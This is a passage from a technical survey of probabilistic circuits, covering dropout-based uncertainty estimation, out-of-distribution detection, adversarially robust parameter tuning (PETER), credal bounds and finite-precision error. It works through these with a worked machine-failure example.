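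The two results are compatible because the 2018 test used the probability of the image, while the 2023 test used the probabilities of the classes given the image. Conditioning divides out the probability of the image. Suppose new machines run at about 40 degrees and old ones at about 60, both with a standard deviation of 5, and a sensor reports 100 degrees. This reading is 8 standard deviations above the mean for old machines and 12 above the mean for new ones. If both ages are equally common, the odds that the machine is old are e⁴⁰ to 1, so the entropy over the two ages is almost zero. But the density of the reading is tiny, and checking it would have shown that something was wrong.

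Ventola and colleagues wanted the class probabilities themselves to reflect this uncertainty. A common method for neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, removes random connections, repeats the prediction many times and measures how much the results vary. In a circuit, one can calculate the mean and variance of these results without sampling. Suppose dropout removes each of the two edges at the root of the machine circuit with probability .1. For a failed first part, the branches contribute .01 and .18, so the output has

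- mean .9 × (.01 + .18) = .171
- variance .9 × .1 × (.01² + .18²) = .0029, or a standard deviation of .054

Tractable dropout inference (TDI) propagates means and variances up through the circuit in one pass. The variance at the root is exact if the circuit is a tree. If nodes share children, their values are correlated, and a program must compute, bound or ignore these correlations. Class probabilities also need an approximation because they are ratios.

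The table gives the percentage of unrelated images that each method flagged, averaged over all possible thresholds:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with TDI | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with Monte Carlo dropout | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple neural network with Monte Carlo dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

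Without dropout, the circuit did worse than the simple neural network, so exact inference gave it no advantage here. TDI came close to Monte Carlo dropout with a single pass instead of 100. But a model that was unsure about every image would get a perfect score in this table, so the number of familiar images a method rejects also matters. At one threshold, TDI wrongly rejected 13.2 per cent of the familiar SVHN images and missed 10.2 per cent of the unfamiliar LSUN images. The plain circuit's error rates at its best threshold were 28.7 and 21.8 per cent. The user has to choose TDI's dropout rate, and the resulting variance indicates uncertainty but doesn't guarantee an error rate.

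Later work tests whole collections of observations instead of single ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses information from nodes throughout a trained circuit, because the likelihood at the root can hide a change. In the machine circuit, a record in which only the first part fails has probability .153, and so does one in which only the second fails, so we would expect about 15 of each among 100 machines. If 30 machines have only the first failure and none has only the second, the likelihood of the collection is the same as with 15 of each, but the nodes for the individual parts would reveal the difference.

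The method calculates its decision threshold without setting aside familiar data, and can indicate which variables have shifted. On tabular data and MNIST, it detected changed collections better than methods based on the root likelihood and several other methods. A user judging a single machine cannot apply a test for collections in the same way.

### Making a trained circuit more robust

Another approach prepares the circuit in advance for changes in the data. *PETER* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) adjusts the parameters of a trained circuit so that it still gives reasonable probabilities to data that differ somewhat from its training data. The method needs only the circuit, not the data it was trained on.

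They measure the size of a change by the Wasserstein distance, which for binary data is the smallest average number of values per record that must be flipped to turn one distribution into another. Raising the share of new machines from 10 to 50 per cent changes the age in 40 per cent of the records. In these records, each part's failure rate also has to fall from .2 to .1, which flips each part's value in a tenth of them. The distance is .4 × (1 + .1 + .1) = .48 flips per record.

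Computing this distance exactly is #P-hard even for distributions whose variables are all independent. PETER instead uses the Circuit-Wasserstein distance, which is fast to compute for two circuits with the same structured-decomposable graph. It is computed by minimizing the total distance that weight moves between branches at each sum node and adding up the children's distances at each product node. For the new share of machines, the Circuit-Wasserstein distance is also .48.

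The Circuit-Wasserstein distance is generally an upper bound on the true distance. For example, the probability of each combination of part states is the same in both settings with unnamed groups of machines, so their true distance is 0. Their Circuit-Wasserstein distance is .064 because it compares the groups as well as the observable parts. A limit on the Circuit-Wasserstein distance can therefore exclude some distributions whose true distance is within that limit.

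PETER trains two copies of the circuit against each other. It trains one copy, the adversary, to represent a distribution within the permitted distance whose samples get low likelihoods from the other copy. It then trains the other copy to raise its likelihood on samples from the adversary. If the circuit is not deterministic, the adversary's exact objective is #P-hard to compute, so PETER minimizes an upper bound on it instead. Gradient steps may also miss the worst distribution, so the procedure does not prove a limit on how badly the final circuit could perform.

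Ciotinga and colleagues tested PETER on seven binary datasets. They flipped one, three or five values in every test record, either at random or one after another so as to lower the ordinary circuit's likelihood as much as possible. They compared the results with those of the ordinary circuit and of RL-TPM, a method from 2022 that trains a robust circuit from data. The table shows the average log-likelihoods for three of the datasets, where higher is better:

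| Data | Flips | Clean: ordinary | Clean: PETER | Clean: RL-TPM | Adversarial: ordinary | Adversarial: PETER | Adversarial: RL-TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 1 | −6.09 | −6.79 | −9.36 | −11.26 | −9.31 | −10.91 |
| NLTCS | 5 | −6.09 | −9.90 | −10.86 | −23.02 | −11.75 | −10.61 |
| Plants | 1 | −14.46 | −14.98 | −21.01 | −23.39 | −19.62 | −22.59 |
| Plants | 5 | −14.46 | −17.23 | −23.64 | −52.40 | −33.30 | −27.54 |
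| DNA | 1 | −79.97 | −81.05 | −82.69 | −87.68 | −85.12 | −86.67 |
| DNA | 5 | −79.97 | −84.23 | −85.85 | −117.82 | −96.08 | −98.24 |

PETER beat the ordinary circuit in all 21 adversarial tests and in 15 of the 21 tests with random flips. Ciotinga and colleagues' figures show that it beat RL-TPM in only 10 of the 21 adversarial tests, although they write that it did so on most of the adversarial test sets. It won six of the seven tests with one flip, three with three flips and one with five. They suggest that the looser distance measure explains the weaker results with more flips. The adversarial flips targeted the ordinary circuit, so flips chosen to harm PETER's circuit might have lowered its likelihood further.

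Models prepared for more adversarial flips assign lower probability to clean data. On NLTCS, preparing for one flip halves the probability of a typical clean record, and preparing for five divides it by 45. Five flips are a lot for a dataset with 16 variables. A model that gave all 2¹⁶ records the same probability would have an average log-likelihood of −11.09 on any test set, which is better than PETER's −11.75 after five adversarial flips. On clean data, PETER lost less likelihood than RL-TPM in 19 of 21 comparisons, and both exceptions were on the MSNBC dataset.

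This kind of robustness concerns likelihoods. PETER can raise the likelihood that the machine circuit assigns to data with a larger share of new machines, but it has no data from which to learn that the share is now .5.

### Bounds for a range of parameters

The owner may not know the share of new machines but be confident that it lies between .1 and .5. If θ is this share, the probability that a machine with a failed first part is new is

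.1θ / (.1θ + .2(1 − θ)) = θ / (2 − θ)

The answer rises with θ, from .053 at θ = .1 to .333 at θ = .5. If θ lies in that range and the failure rates and graph are correct, the owner can rely on these bounds without knowing θ exactly. If θ could take any value from 0 to 1, the answer could too. The guarantee is therefore weaker than one that covers every parameter setting, but stronger than one that covers only the learned setting. If the true share were .6, the correct answer would be .429, which is outside the interval.

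Sensitivity analysis can also start from a conclusion and find the parameter values that preserve it. In Darwiche's example of the disputed fault probability, the answer stays below .2 as long as θ is below one third.

A credal sum-product network extends this idea to a whole circuit. As *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) explains, each sum node has a credal set, a convex set of permitted weight distributions, instead of fixed weights. To find the smallest output, a program works upwards from the inputs and chooses the weights that minimize the value of each sum node; to find the largest, it chooses the weights that maximize it. This works for marginals because all values are non-negative, so raising a child's value never lowers its parent's. The choices at different nodes must also be independent. For a failed first part, the root's children have values .1 and .2, so the output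 ranges from .15, if half the machines are new, to .19, if one in ten is.

Conditional probabilities need more care because the numerator and denominator depend on the same parameters. For the probability that the machine is old given the failure, the numerator lies between .10 and .18 and the denominator between .15 and .19. Dividing the extremes gives an interval from .53 to 1.2, which includes impossible values. The correct interval is .667 to .947, because each value of θ determines both the numerator and the denominator.

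When several parameters are uncertain, the interval can grow quickly. If the failure rate of the first part is also uncertain, between .05 and .15 in new machines and between .15 and .25 in old ones, the probability that a machine with this failure is new lies between .022 and .5.

Bayesian networks with credal sets are called credal networks, and computing exact bounds on their conditional probabilities is NP-hard. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) applies circuits to such networks by relaxing constraints. This can make bounds easier to compute, and the bounds remain valid but may be too wide. Suppose two parts have the same unknown failure rate r, between .1 and .2. The probability that the first fails and the second works is r(1 − r), which lies between .09 and .16. A program that lets the two rates differ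 gets an interval from .08 to .18, which contains the correct one.

### Finite precision

A circuit's answers are exact only in real-number arithmetic. Computers round almost every result, and numbers can become too small or too large to store.

Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, proves that rounding causes little error in many compiled circuits. His theorem covers logical circuits in which every OR is a decision about one variable, evaluated with non-negative weights. Rounding to double precision introduces a relative error of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, used here as the unit of error. The error of a product is at most about the sum of its factors' errors plus two units, and the error of a sum is at most the larger of its terms' errors plus one unit. In a decomposable circuit, the factors of a product share no variables, so the total error is at most 4n − 2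 units, where n is the number of variables. Without decomposability, a circuit could square its result repeatedly, roughly doubling the error each time.

The bound does not depend on the values of the weights, so it still holds after training as long as the weights stay non-negative. It does not require determinism either. Even with ten million variables and billions of operations, it guarantees about eight correct digits. For the logical encoding of a machine with thirty parts, which has 184 propositions, it guarantees more than twelve.

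The theorem assumes that every number stays within the range the computer can store, but in practice numbers often fall outside it. The smallest positive numbers in double precision are around 10⁻³⁰⁸. The probability that all 1,000 parts of an old machine have failed would be about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹, which the computer would round to 0. A conditional query with this evidence would then return 0/0, although the evidence is possible under the model.

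Bryant evaluated 1,000 combinations of formulas and random weights in double precision. Of these, 419 overflowed and 209 underflowed. Failures were less frequent with the weights supplied with the formulas, at 45 in 100. He then stored a separate, much larger exponent with each number, which handled all 1,000 cases and took only 7 per cent more time. Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they took about 90 times as long as this format and ran out of memory in 50 cases.

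When some weights are negative, rounding error is no longer guaranteed to stay small. In double precision, for example, 10⁻²⁰ + 1 − 1 gives 0, because the first addition rounds to 1. Bryant describes formulas for which no fixed number of digits is enough. When weights have mixed signs, he first computes an interval that must contain the true result, and uses exact fractions only if the interval is too wide.

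Small devices may compute with far fewer digits to save energy. *ProbLP* (Shah, Galindez Olascoaga and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many bits a given arithmetic circuit needs to keep its error within a chosen limit. Setting all indicators to 1 gives the largest value each node can take, and replacing additions with minimums gives a lower bound on its non-zero values. Both bounds depend on the parameters, so further training requires a new analysis.

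The error also depends on the type of query. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, which limits the absolute error. But computing a conditional probability divides this error by the probability of the evidence. An error of .0001 in the numerator becomes .0005 if the evidence has probability .19, and .5 if it has probability .0002. Floating-point numbers limit the relative error, so rare evidence does not magnify it in this way.

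Shah and colleagues allowed an absolute error of .01 in a circuit that recognizes a person's activity from smartphone sensors. With fixed-point numbers, marginals needed 15 bits after the binary point, but conditional probabilities needed more than 64. Floating-point numbers with 14 mantissa bits and 9 exponent bits were enough for both, and used a third less energy than the usual 32-bit format. If the device reports an activity whenever its probability exceeds .60, an error of .01 can change the decision only when the exact probability is between .59 and .61.
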